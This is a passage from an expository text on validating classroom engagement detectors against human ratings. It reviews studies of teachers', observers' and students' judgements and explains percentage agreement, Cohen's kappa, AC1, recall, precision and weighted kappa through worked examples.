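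Choosing experienced teachers doesn't seem to close the gap between teachers' ratings and students' own reports. In the German data, years of teaching had no significant effect on that gap for emotional well-being or social inclusion, and the more experienced teachers slightly underestimated students' academic self-concept. Teachers who felt more confident about teaching inclusive classes rated their students' emotional well-being a little higher relative to what the students reported (0.14).

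In an earlier meta-analysis that Kaufmann reviews, teachers judged achievement more accurately when the question was very specific and when they knew what test their judgements would be checked against. Zurbriggen and colleagues describe a similar result for emotions, where teachers' ratings matched students' reports better for a particular topic such as fractions than for maths in general. "Was Lena working on the diagram just now?" is therefore a safer item than "Is Lena an engaged student?"

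A validation study can also test for bias by having annotators who know nothing about the students' marks or diagnoses rate the same intervals as the teacher, then comparing the gap between teacher and annotators across groups. Suppose the teacher rates students with special needs half a level lower than the annotators do, but matches the annotators for everyone else. Either those students' reputation is influencing the teacher, or the teacher knows something that the recording doesn't show. Discussing some of the disputed clips with the teacher after all ratings are locked may reveal which. A remark like "He always copies from the board when he's given up" shows knowledge of the student's habits, while "He never listens" sounds more like reputation.

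### Judging a moment from video

For states that last only seconds, researchers have mostly tested the judgements of people other than the class's teacher. In *Can Computers Outperform Humans in Detecting User Zone-Outs?*, Bosch and D'Mello (2022) recorded people's faces and upper bodies while they read on a computer. Nine untrained observers and a machine learning model then judged ten-second videos for mind wandering, and the readers' own reports served as the reference.

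The researchers measured accuracy as AUC, the probability that a rater or model gives a higher score to a random clip of a reader who was mind wandering than to a random clip of one who was not. Guessing produces an AUC of 0.5. The pooled judgements of the nine observers reached 0.589, which means they would put only about 59 of 100 such pairs in the right order. The model reached 0.598.

Adding observers beyond the first three or four brought little improvement. Pooling makes the ratings more stable, but it can't add information that the video lacks. Silent reading is a hard test, since an absorbed reader and a daydreaming one may both sit still and face the screen. Trained annotators or a teacher who knew the readers might do better. A classroom also offers more clues than a reading task, including whether a student can answer a question. The result is still strong evidence against treating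 quick judgements of a face as the truth about attention.

When Bosch and D'Mello combined the model with the human judgements, AUC rose to 0.644. People and software must therefore have made some of their errors on different clips, probably because they used partly different cues. Two sources can be equally accurate and still disagree often, which complicates judging software by its agreement with people.

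### Observed behaviour and brain activity

In *Effects of context on the neural correlates of attention*, Grammer, Xu and Lenartowicz (2021) measured students' attention with electroencephalography (EEG) rather than self-report. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The study focused on alpha waves, rhythms of about 8 to 12 cycles per second. Over the visual areas at the back of the head, alpha waves tend to weaken when a person pays attention and strengthen when attention lapses.

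In one study, 23 college students attended a lesson on educational neuroscience in small groups. Each group had a lecture, a video, a group discussion and independent work, in that order, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Trained annotators watched the recordings and labelled each student attentive or inattentive minute by minute, based on posture, gaze and involvement in the activity. The average of their ratings had excellent reliability, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97.

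The annotators labelled 2% of intervals inattentive during the lecture, 6% during independent work, 17% during the video and 22% during group discussion. Average EEG alpha power, where a lower value suggests more attention, was 1.78 during group discussion, 1.80 during independent work, 2.17 during the lecture and 2.96 during the video. By both measures, students seemed to pay less attention to the video than to the lecture, although the difference in the annotators' ratings just missed statistical significance. Group discussion was the least attentive activity according to the annotators but, together with independent work, the most attentive according to the EEG.

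Grammer and colleagues noticed that students looked away more often during group work than during the lecture. In a discussion, looking away may mean turning to a classmate or thinking about what to say. A rule that works well when everyone should be facing the front can therefore wrongly rate students in a discussion as inattentive. Students also learn over years of school to make eye contact and look interested, so they may appear more engaged in a lecture than they are.

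But the EEG should not be treated as the correct answer. Alpha power also rises when less visual information comes in or when listening dominates. The researchers argue that this did not cause their results, because lighting was similar throughout, students' eyes were open, and alpha was highest during the video, when there was plenty to look at. They concede that alpha is less well tested as a measure of attention to sound, which makes up most of a lecture. Two similar classroom studies also had different results for video. And because every group did the activities in the same order in a single session, differences between lecture and discussion could be due to one coming at the start of the lesson and the other later.

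The data do not establish the paper's claim that behavioural observation is more subjective and prone to error than EEG. The coders were highly consistent, and the researchers had no third measure, such as students' own reports, to show whether observation or EEG was right about the discussion. A validation should report results separately for lectures, discussions and individual work, because the reference rating may be accurate in one setting and misleading in another.

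### Observers and students in the same lessons

Researchers rarely collect live observations and self-reports in the same lessons. Zambrano and colleagues collected both from their 124 middle-school students over two days of regular science lessons. The students played Crystal Island, a game in which they investigate a disease outbreak at a research station. Two certified BROMP observers recorded 1,716 emotional states, about 14 per student.

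The self-reports were part of the game's story. A character texted students to ask how they felt, and they chose one answer from a list. The researchers adapted the observers' categories for the age group, changing "engaged concentration" to "focused" and "delight" to "happy", and added "nervous", which observers find harder to recognise. Students made 547 reports, nearly all prompted when a student reached a milestone in the game.

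The table shows how often each state appeared. Its last column gives the correlation between two detectors of that state, one trained on the observers' codes and the other on the students' reports.

| State | Observers' codes | Students' reports | Correlation between detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrating / focused | 82.2% | 28.9% | 0.20 |
| Bored | 4.7% | 31.7% | 0.09 |
| Confused | 6.6% | 13.4% | 0.01 |
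| Delighted / happy | 1.3% | 16.8% | 0.24 |
| Frustrated | 5.1% | 7.6% | 0.16 |

Observers judged students to be concentrating 82.2% of the time, while students reported being focused 28.9% of the time and bored slightly more often. If both sets of figures described the same moments, observers and students would have disagreed about concentration at least 53% of the time, which is the difference between the two percentages.

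The observers and students did not describe the same moments, however. Observers watched each student in turn, perhaps halfway through a book or an experiment in the game. Students mostly gave their reports just after reaching a milestone, when they might have been pleased with themselves or wondering what to do next. Some of the gap may therefore reflect real changes in how they felt. Zambrano and colleagues note that earlier studies using each method found similar rates, so the contrast is probably not specific to this game. But nobody can calculate from these percentages how often observers misjudged students.

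The detectors avoid the timing problem because they estimate a student's state from the log of actions in the game. The researchers could therefore apply the self-report and observer-based detectors to the same 15,964 clips of 20 seconds each. Detectors of the same state correlated positively but weakly. Oddly, the detector trained on students' reports of boredom correlated more strongly with the observer-based detector of confusion (0.17) than with the one for boredom (0.09).

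The correlations must be weak partly because of errors in the detectors, whose AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, well above chance but far from perfect. Such errors lower the correlation between two detectors, so the low figures exaggerate how much the observers and students disagreed. Developers still have good reason not to treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

Students with higher boredom scores also tended to report less interest in the activity, whether the scores came from the detector based on self-reports (a correlation of −0.31) or the one based on observation (−0.27). This would be hard to explain if either source were mostly noise. Higher scores from the self-report detector were also associated with lower confidence in one's own abilities (−0.29), and higher scores from the observation detector with learning less (−0.39). However, only 46 students had data on learning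 gains, and higher self-report detector scores were also associated with learning less (−0.23). This is too little evidence to conclude that observers are better at spotting the boredom that harms learning.

### Whom to believe

Teachers can use context and their knowledge of a student to interpret what they see, but knowing a student well also creates a halo effect. Lena's teacher may be able to make sense of her silence but, for the same reason, may miss that she is having an unusually bad day.

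Students have the best access to their own feelings, including those they would rather not show classmates, but their reports can be unreliable. According to Zambrano and colleagues, students may want to look good, give a minimal answer to get rid of the question, deliberately answer falsely, or fail to notice that they are getting frustrated. Two students may use "bored" for different experiences, and being asked can change how a student feels afterwards. In one project they cite, students were so uncomfortable labelling videos of themselves that the researchers abandoned the procedure.

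Trained observers have less of a stake than teachers in how engaged students seem, and they don't know who gets good marks. But they rely on visible signs of engagement, which some students show less than others, partly for cultural reasons. BROMP's developers therefore work with local observers to adapt the coding scheme for use in other countries.

Some researchers recommend checking that self-reports and outside observations match before relying on either. Zambrano and colleagues reject this as a general requirement, because the two may capture different parts of a student's experience. Zurbriggen and colleagues similarly treat differences between teachers' and students' ratings as information that needs explaining, rather than as errors by the teachers.

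It is reasonable to treat disagreements between sources as differences of perspective, but if every disagreement counts as one, no rating can ever be wrong. Investigators can avoid this by writing down beforehand what each source should be able to judge. If the teacher says that a student was writing at 10:14 and the recording shows her pen on the desk, the teacher made a mistake. But if the teacher says that the student was interested and the student says that she was bored, the recording can't show who is right. For a score meant to measure interest, investigators need the student's answer as well as the teacher's, and they should report the system's agreement with each separately.

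## Calculating percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

After matching each human rating to the system's label for the same student-interval, investigators can count how often the two agree. Suppose Lena's teacher has rated 200 student-intervals, 20 for each of ten students, as engaged or disengaged, and a camera system has labelled the same 200. The teacher rated half of them engaged, which is unusual in a real class but keeps the arithmetic easy. A confusion matrix shows how many intervals received each combination of the two labels.

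| | Teacher: engaged | Teacher: disengaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: engaged | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| System: disengaged | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The two cells of 85 count the intervals on which the system and the teacher agreed. In the 15 intervals at the bottom left, the system reported disengagement and the teacher saw engagement. In the 15 at the top right, the reverse was true.

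### The two formulas

Percentage agreement is the number of matches divided by the number of intervals, here (85 + 85)/200 = 0.85, or 85%. In formulas its symbol is *po*, for observed agreement.

The weakness of percentage agreement is that some matches would occur even if the system's labels had nothing to do with the students. The medical statistician Martin Bland (2015) gives an invented example in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*. One observer answers "yes" for 20 of 100 subjects and "no" for the other 80, while a second answers "no" every time. They agree on 80 of the 100 subjects, although the second observer could have given the same answers without looking at any of them.

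Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, discounts such matches:

kappa = (*po* − *pe*)/(1 − *pe*)

Here *pe* is chance agreement, the expected share of intervals on which the teacher and the system would match if they labelled them independently.

1. The teacher rated 100 of 200 intervals engaged, a share of 0.50. The system's share is also 0.50.
2. If the labels were independent, both would say "engaged" in 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 of the intervals.
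3. The shares for "disengaged" are 0.50 and 0.50 as well, so both would say "disengaged" in another 0.25.
4. Chance agreement is the sum, *pe* = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.
5. The agreement beyond chance is *po* − *pe* = 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35.
6. The most that anyone could achieve beyond chance is 1 − *pe* = 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.
7. Kappa is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70.

Across the 200 intervals, chance alone would produce 100 matches. The system reached 170, which is 70 of the 100 possible matches beyond chance.

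The steps are the same when the two sources use the categories at different rates. Bland gives a real example in which 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren reported, in a questionnaire and in an interview, whether they had ever smoked a cigarette. One method produced 63 yes and 31 no answers, and the other produced 67 and 27. The two answers matched for 86 children, so *po* is 86/94 = 0.915. Chance agreement is (63/94 × 67/94) + (31/94 × 27/94) = 0.572, and kappa is 0.343/0.428 = 0.80. A third category would add a third product to the sum.

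### What "chance" means

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if the teacher and the classifier each kept their own category frequencies but their labels were unrelated. Neither is guessing in this example. The teacher has reasons for each rating, and most classifiers always give the same label to the same input.

Chance agreement can be pictured by writing the system's 200 labels on cards, shuffling them and dealing one to each interval. Each category still has 100 cards, but they are now assigned at random, so on average 100 of the 200 will match the teacher's ratings. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for prediction models, defines the chance term in kappa using this kind of shuffle.

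Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own category frequencies. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) compare it with two older coefficients, one that pools the two raters' frequencies and one that treats all categories as equally likely. All three give 0.70 for the teacher and the system because both used the two categories equally often. The coefficients can differ when the frequencies are uneven.

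In one special case, kappa does measure guessing. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), a forensic paper, describes a hypothetical observer who sometimes perceives the truth and otherwise guesses, choosing each category as often as it really occurs. Kappa then equals the share of cases in which the observer perceived the truth. In the engagement example, the system would know the answer in 140 intervals and guess in the other 60, getting 30 of those right by luck, for a total of 170 matches.

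This interpretation fits the numbers, but they would fit equally well if the system had never guessed and had consistently labelled note-takers as disengaged. Real judgement, in the forensic paper's words, "comes in all shades of gray between guessing and infallible perception". Uebersax instead examines kappa's limits with a signal detection model, in which a rater forms an uncertain impression and applies a cut-off to it. This is closer to what an engagement classifier does when it computes a score and labels everything below a cut-off "disengaged".

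Agreement better than chance is not much of an achievement, because chance is only a baseline. Artstein and Poesio quote Cohen as calling it trivial to know that kappa is beyond chance, "since one usually expects much more than this".

### Kappa of 1, 0 and below 0

Kappa is 1 when every label matches. Otherwise it is always lower than percentage agreement, so a kappa of 0.70 beside 85% agreement does not in itself indicate an error.

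A kappa of 0 means two raters agree exactly as often as chance predicts. A system that labelled all 200 intervals "engaged" would match the teacher on 100 of them, an observed agreement of 0.50. Chance agreement would also be (0.50 × 1) + (0.50 × 0) = 0.50, so kappa would be 0. Bland's observer who always says "no" also gets a kappa of 0, despite 80% agreement.

A kappa below 0 means that the system and the teacher match less often than chance predicts. If somebody swapped the system's codes for "engaged" and "disengaged" during export, the 170 matches would become 30. Observed agreement would fall to 0.15 and kappa to (0.15 − 0.50)/0.50 = −0.70. A large negative kappa is therefore a reason to check the codes before drawing conclusions about the system.

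Kappa can also be slightly negative without any such mistake. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates software for extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality rating, even though 78.6% of the scores were identical. Nearly all the scores fell into one category, so the agreement expected by chance was higher than 78.6%.

### Two early detectors of mind wandering

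Percentage agreement and kappa can differ widely, as older research on attention during reading clearly shows. *Toward a Real-time (Day) Dreamcatcher* (Mills and D'Mello, 2015) reviews two detectors from 2014. In both studies, people reading on a computer were occasionally asked whether their minds were wandering, and software tried to predict their answers. A detector that used eye movements was correct 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28. The other, which used skin conductance and temperature, was correct 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.22.

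The second detector had slightly higher percentage agreement than the first but a slightly lower kappa. Rearranging the kappa formula shows that the published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.61 for the first and 0.67 for the second, so more of the second detector's agreement would be expected by chance. On these figures, neither detector was of much practical use, although "72% accurate" could easily give a school the opposite impression. Both detectors were compared with readers' own reports, so the figures don't measure agreement with teachers.

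Kappa is the improvement over chance agreement as a share of the maximum possible improvement, so it should not be read as percentage points above chance. Mills and D'Mello built a third detector from reading times and features of the text, without any sensors, and got a kappa of 0.207. They describe this as an accuracy of "20% above chance". Readers reported mind wandering at 31.3% of the prompts. If the detector had predicted it equally often, chance agreement would have been about 57%, and a kappa of 0.207 would correspond to 66% accuracy, which is nine percentage points above chance.

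### Moderate, substantial, almost perfect

Many papers describe kappa values with adjectives, usually taken from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Bland prints their labels beside a later version by the statistician Douglas Altman.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Good |
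| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| Below 0 | Poor | No label |

Landis and Koch call these ranges "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, read the same patients' records. Each sorted the patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 from New Orleans. The published counts give kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both in the range labelled "fair", although the neurologists disagreed about more than half the patients in each group.

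The main trouble with using the kappa labels as pass marks is that they don't reflect the consequences of a wrong engagement score. A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" whether the score prompts a glance at Lena's table or a call to her parents.

The boundaries also exaggerate tiny differences. If the teacher's ratings are still evenly split, 160 matches out of 200 give a kappa of 0.60, which counts as "moderate" agreement, while 161 give 0.61, which counts as "substantial". The teacher might rate one interval differently just by looking up a second later, and any kappa from a sample is uncertain by far more than 0.01. Kappa also depends on how common each category is, so agreement can be described differently in two classes even if the system makes the same kinds of mistakes in both.

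Other fields use other cut-offs. Artstein and Poesio describe the convention in content analysis, where researchers want more than 0.80 and allow only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. The engagement system's 0.70 could therefore be called substantial, good or barely usable, depending on which scale the vendor cites. From their own work with annotated language data, Artstein and Poesio favour 0.80 if a threshold is needed. But they doubt that one threshold suits every purpose, and ask researchers to publish the confusion matrix so that readers can see disagreements on the less common categories.

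There is still a case for keeping a common convention. Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording, which makes it harder for vendors to exaggerate their results. A vendor who follows the scale has to describe a kappa of 0.45 as "moderate" agreement rather than "excellent". AgreeStat, which publishes a handbook on agreement between raters, reports that researchers with long experience of kappa have found the scale useful. It is still used, for instance in *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares AI models' errors with people's on questions about images.

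A sensible compromise is to keep the adjective as shorthand, name the scale it comes from, and print the number and the confusion matrix next to it. A school should decide whether to use a system based on limits it sets before seeing any results, such as how many disengaged students the system may miss and how many false alarms a teacher can tolerate in one lesson.

### Missed disengagement and false alarms

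The school cannot tell from percentage agreement or kappa whether a system stays within such limits. The table below compares three systems on the teacher's 200 ratings. System A is the one from the original example.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both engaged | 85 | 100 | 70 |
| Both disengaged | 85 | 70 | 100 |
| Teacher disengaged, system engaged | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Teacher engaged, system disengaged | 15 | 0 | 30 |
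| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Recall for "disengaged" | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Precision for "disengaged" | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Recall is the share of the intervals the teacher rated disengaged that the system also labelled disengaged. For System A it is 85/(85 + 15) = 0.85. Precision is the share of the intervals the system labelled disengaged that the teacher also rated disengaged. For System A this is also 85/(85 + 15) = 0.85, but only because its two kinds of error are equally frequent.

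System B misses 30 of the 100 disengaged intervals and never raises a false alarm. System C catches all 100, but 30 of its 130 alerts are for students the teacher considered engaged. A teacher who wants a discreet prompt may well prefer C, since an unnecessary glance does little harm. If the school plans to put the labels on students' records, C's false alarms are much more serious.

Both measures must be reported with the category they refer to. System B's recall is 0.70 for "disengaged" but 1.00 for "engaged", so a vendor could truthfully advertise "100% recall" even though the system misses 30% of the disengagement.

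Some researchers combine recall and precision into a single number, F1, their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum). *Automated gaze-based mind wandering detection during computerized learning in classrooms* reports an F1 of 0.59 for detecting mind wandering among high-school students learning biology from tutoring software, well above the 0.24 expected by chance. But F1, too, does not show whether missed cases or false alerts are more common. Recall and precision could both be 0.59, or recall could be 0.90 and precision only 0.44, which would mean that most of the alerts were false.

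### Which students, and who is right

The confusion matrix combines the results for all ten students, so it can hide the fact that a system works well for most of them and very badly for a few. In the original table, the 30 disagreements might be spread evenly, three to a student. Or all 15 false alarms might be Lena's, because she writes with her head down, and all 15 misses might be Omar's, because he daydreams facing the board. The system would then match the teacher on every interval for the other eight students, but on only five out of 20 for Lena and for Omar. Kappa (0.70), recall and precision are the same in both cases, so only a separate count for each student would show the difference.

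Kappa treats the teacher and the system the same way, so swapping them in the table leaves it unchanged. Recall and precision are calculated as if the teacher's ratings were correct, so the same swap turns each into the other. This convention doesn't show that the teacher was right. Omar may have been listening after all in some of his 15 intervals, and the teacher may have rated him by reputation.

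The 170 matches need the same caution, because two observers, as Artstein and Poesio point out, can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

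## Unequal categories, ordered scales and the choice of statistic

Half the ratings in that example were "disengaged", far more than in most real data. In DAiSEE, a public dataset of people learning online, only 516 of the 8,925 labelled clips (6%) are at the lower two of the four engagement levels (Li, 2026, *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy*). Suppose Lena's teacher rates another 200 student-intervals in a livelier lesson and marks 180 engaged, while the system again gets 30 wrong.

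| | Teacher: engaged | Teacher: disengaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: engaged | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| System: disengaged | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The two still match on 170 intervals, so percentage agreement remains 85%. Chance agreement is much higher, at (0.90 × 0.90) + (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.82, because both label 90% of intervals "engaged". Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.17, down from 0.70. Shuffling the system's labels would produce 164 matches on average, only six fewer than the actual labels produce.

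The system found five of the 20 disengaged intervals, and 15 of its 20 alerts were false. A system that labelled every interval "engaged" would match the teacher on 180 of the 200 intervals, or 90%, but its kappa would be 0.

This problem comes up whenever the category of interest is rare. Franck, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, tested software that analyses recorded chemistry lectures and marks which of 24 behaviours occurred in each two-minute interval. For rare behaviours, such as a student giving a presentation, always answering "no" would be right at least 95% of the time, so the researchers report recall instead of accuracy. Their system matched the consensus of five trained coders on 2,013 of 2,160 labels, or 93%. But many of those labels were for behaviours that never occurred in the test lectures, and accuracy averaged over the ten that did occur was 80%.

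Choosing a system by its accuracy can therefore mean choosing one that misses what the school wants to find. Of the 11 methods that Li compared on DAiSEE, the one with the highest average accuracy detected only 10.9% of the clips showing confusion and 14.8% of those showing frustration. Li had already built that model into a classroom prototype because of its accuracy. Recall can also mislead when it is the only figure reported. Another method, which Li trained to give rare cases extra weight, detected 62% of the clips showing frustration but also flagged 59% of the clips that did not.

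### Prevalence and bias

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* sets out two odd features of kappa that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when both sources put most cases in the same category, which statisticians call the prevalence effect. Kappa can also be higher when the two sources use the categories at different rates than when they use them at the same rates. This is the bias effect, where "bias" means only that difference in rates.

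Only part of the drop in kappa in the livelier lesson comes from prevalence. System A, from the balanced example, correctly labelled 85% of the engaged intervals and 85% of the disengaged ones. If it did equally well in the livelier lesson, it would get 153 of the 180 engaged intervals and 17 of the 20 disengaged ones right. That is again 170 matches, or 85%, but kappa would be 0.46 instead of 0.70. This fall is due to prevalence, because the system's error rates have not changed. Kappa falls further, to 0.17, because the system in the new table finds only five disengaged intervals where System A would find 17.

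Comparing these two systems also demonstrates the bias effect. On the same set of intervals, both match the teacher 85% of the time. The system in the table flags 20 intervals, the same number as the teacher, while System A flags 44. Because System A and the teacher use "disengaged" at different rates, chance agreement is lower (0.72) and kappa is higher. System A is also the better detector here, even though its kappa is higher because it disagrees with the teacher about how common disengagement is.

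That doesn't always happen. Suppose the 165 and five matches in the table stayed the same, but all 30 disagreements were intervals that the teacher rated disengaged and the system labelled engaged. Kappa would rise slightly, from 0.17 to 0.22, although the system would now find only five of the 35 intervals the teacher rated disengaged.

Because of these effects, a school can't conclude from a kappa of 0.70 in one study and 0.46 in another that the first system makes fewer mistakes. To compare the systems, it needs the base rates from both studies or, preferably, their confusion matrices.

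### Paradox or warning?

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* reports that doctors and researchers have long been unhappy with kappa because it can be low when agreement is high. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls this a paradox and discusses an alternative. The two common replacements for kappa change only its chance term.

PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) always sets chance agreement at 0.50 for two categories. The formula then reduces to twice the percentage agreement minus one, which gives (2 × 0.85) − 1 = 0.70 for the table.

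Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement from the average share of intervals that the two sources put in each category. Here that share is 0.90 for "engaged", so chance agreement is 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.82. With two categories, this chance term can't exceed 0.50, and it shrinks as one category becomes more common, whereas kappa's grows.

The case for AC1 is strongest when the common category is easy to recognise. If a teacher and an observer both see a student writing busily and both record "engaged", neither is guessing, so it seems wrong to attribute most of those matches to chance. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, supports AC1 over kappa for psychiatric diagnoses. Defenders of kappa reply that it is rightly low in such tables, because agreeing about the common category is easy and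 the raters have not shown that they can recognise the rare one.

The table below tests both views on the livelier lesson by comparing the system in the example with three others: one that labels every interval "engaged", one that assigns its 20 alerts to intervals at random, and System A.

| | System in the example | Always "engaged" | Random alerts (average) | System A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged intervals found | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
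| Percentage agreement | 85% | 90% | 82% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| PABAK | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| AC1 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

PABAK is percentage agreement on a different scale, so it ranks the systems in the same order and adds no information. AC1 is highest for the system that never flags anybody, and it is higher for the system that misses 15 disengaged intervals than for System A, which misses three. That order is useless for finding disengaged students. Kappa ranks the systems correctly, although it makes System A look worse here than in the balanced class.

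The same question can arise with teachers' own ratings. Uçar, Aldabe and colleagues (2026), in *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context*, had pairs of teachers judge whether secondary students could answer each of 90 computer-generated questions. The teachers agreed on 74.4%, with a kappa of 0.109 and an AC1 of 0.643. The researchers attribute the gap to the kappa paradox and describe AC1 as the more reliable coefficient. But we can estimate from the three published figures that both teachers said "no" to about four questions and disagreed on about 23. If the purpose was to weed out unanswerable questions, the low kappa correctly reflected how little the teachers agreed on which ones to remove.

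A rare category does not always produce a low kappa. Nasiar, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal LLM-based approach for detecting Disengagement from Task Goal*, used a video-language model to find students doing something unrelated to a maths problem on a digital whiteboard, such as drawing smiley faces. The model flagged about 11% of the recordings, close to the 10% in the example. Kappa was 0.71, not far below the 0.79 that two human coders had reached on separate recordings. Precision was 78% and recall was 76%. It is unclear from the paper whether the 0.71 comes from the videos used to refine the instructions or from those held back for testing.

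AC1 is still useful, for example as a second figure when two human raters have coded a sample with hardly any disengagement. But it needs its own scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that the Landis and Koch adjectives do not apply to AC1, so a vendor who describes an AC1 of 0.82 as "almost perfect" is using a label meant for kappa.

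A simpler solution is to report agreement for each category. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) notes that Cicchetti and Feinstein raised this possibility in 1990, because researchers may want to know about positive and negative answers separately. For "disengaged", agreement is twice the number of shared labels divided by the total number of times the two sources used the label: (2 × 5)/(20 + 20) = 0.25, which is also the F1 score for disengagement. For "engaged", it is 330/360 = 0.92. These two numbers describe the system better than 0.17, 0.70 or 0.82.

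Separate figures for each category are essential when one category never occurs. If both sources record "engaged" every time, chance agreement is 1 and the kappa formula divides zero by zero. According to Franck and colleagues, the developers of their lecture-coding scheme avoided this by reporting Jaccard similarity for each behaviour. This is the number of intervals in which both raters marked the behaviour divided by the number in which at least one did. For disengagement in the example, it is 5/35 = 0.14.

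### Evening out the base rates

A researcher can also raise kappa by changing the mix of cases. Zambrano and colleagues did this openly, to compare boredom detectors based on live observations fairly with those based on students' own reports. Observers had coded boredom in only 4.7% of their observations, while students reported it far more often. The researchers discarded most of the observations without boredom, which raised the share with boredom to 32.0%, and then trained and tested the observer-based detector again.

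The boredom detector's kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.47, but its AUC was 0.80 both times. AUC compares a randomly chosen bored moment with a randomly chosen moment without boredom, so it does not depend on how common boredom is.

The researchers discarded the cases before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the second detector was not quite the same as the first. Even so, the base rate alone could account for a change of this size. A detector that flags 60% of bored moments and 15% of all others would have a kappa of 0.20 if boredom occurred 4.7% of the time, and 0.46 if it occurred 32% of the time. Percentage agreement would fall from 84% to 77% over the same change.

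The pattern was less clear for other states. For delight, kappa rose from 0.11 to 0.47, but AUC also rose, from 0.75 to 0.84, and there were only 23 observations of delight to learn from. For concentration, whose share the researchers cut from 82.2% to 29.1%, kappa stayed at 0.19 while AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.60.

The base rate matters in practice even when the AUC is stable. Only about one in six of the imaginary detector's alerts is correct when boredom is rare, compared with nearly two in three when it makes up a third of the data. A vendor who tested on the evened-out data would be advertising more reliable alerts than teachers would get in an ordinary lesson. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that non-random sampling can substantially bias estimates of agreement. Developers may have good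 reasons for evening out their training data, but the test data should have the base rate of the classrooms where the system will be used, or the analysis should weight the cases to restore it.

### Ordered levels

On a scale from 1 (not engaged) to 4 (very engaged), confusing 3 with 4 is a smaller mistake than confusing 1 with 4. Ordinary kappa treats both as complete disagreements. Cohen introduced a weighted version for ordered scales in 1968 (Banerjee, 1999, *Beyond kappa*).

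Weighted kappa gives each pair of ratings a penalty based on how far apart they are. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty in the data to the average penalty expected by chance. Linear weights use the distance itself, so ratings one, two or three levels apart get penalties of 1, 2 and 3. Quadratic weights use the square of the distance, so the penalties are 1, 4 and 9.

Suppose a teacher and a system each rate 200 intervals, use the four levels equally often and agree on 140. By chance, the average distance between their ratings would be 1.25 levels and the average squared distance 2.5. If the other 60 pairs are all one level apart, both observed averages are 60/200 = 0.3. Linear weighted kappa is then 1 − 0.3/1.25 = 0.76, and quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.3/2.5 = 0.88. The next table adds a system whose 60 disagreements with the teacher are all two levels apart.

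| | Mistakes of one level | Mistakes of two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.88 | 0.52 |

So a report that gives only "kappa = 0.88" could describe the same data as one that gives "kappa = 0.60". Weighted kappa can exceed percentage agreement, which unweighted kappa never does. In the study by Uçar and colleagues, the teachers who sorted questions into six levels of thinking chose the same level 36.5% of the time, but their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.38.

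*Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation*, which compares agreement coefficients for ratings of pairs of biology texts, calls the weights arbitrary. Investigators do have to choose them, and should do so before seeing the results. Linear weights suit a scale whose steps matter about equally, and quadratic weights suit one where large errors are much worse than small ones. If the display turns red below level 3, confusing 2 with 3 changes what the teacher sees and confusing 3 with 4 does not, but both weightings treat the two errors equally. In that case the investigators should also convert the ratings to "red" and "not red" and report recall and precision.

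Gwet's coefficient also has a weighted version, AC2, and the dispute about skewed data applies to it as well. Becerra and Cobos (2025), in *Leveraging Peer, Self, and Teacher Assessments for Generative AI-Enhanced Feedback*, compared the scores that a teacher, classmates and the speakers gave to 46 student presentations on a five-point rubric. On the same ratings, weighted kappa was between 0.22 and 0.30, while AC2 was between 0.58 and 0.63. The evaluators gave identical scores about half the time. A reader who saw only kappa would think the teacher and students agreed much less than a reader who saw only AC2.

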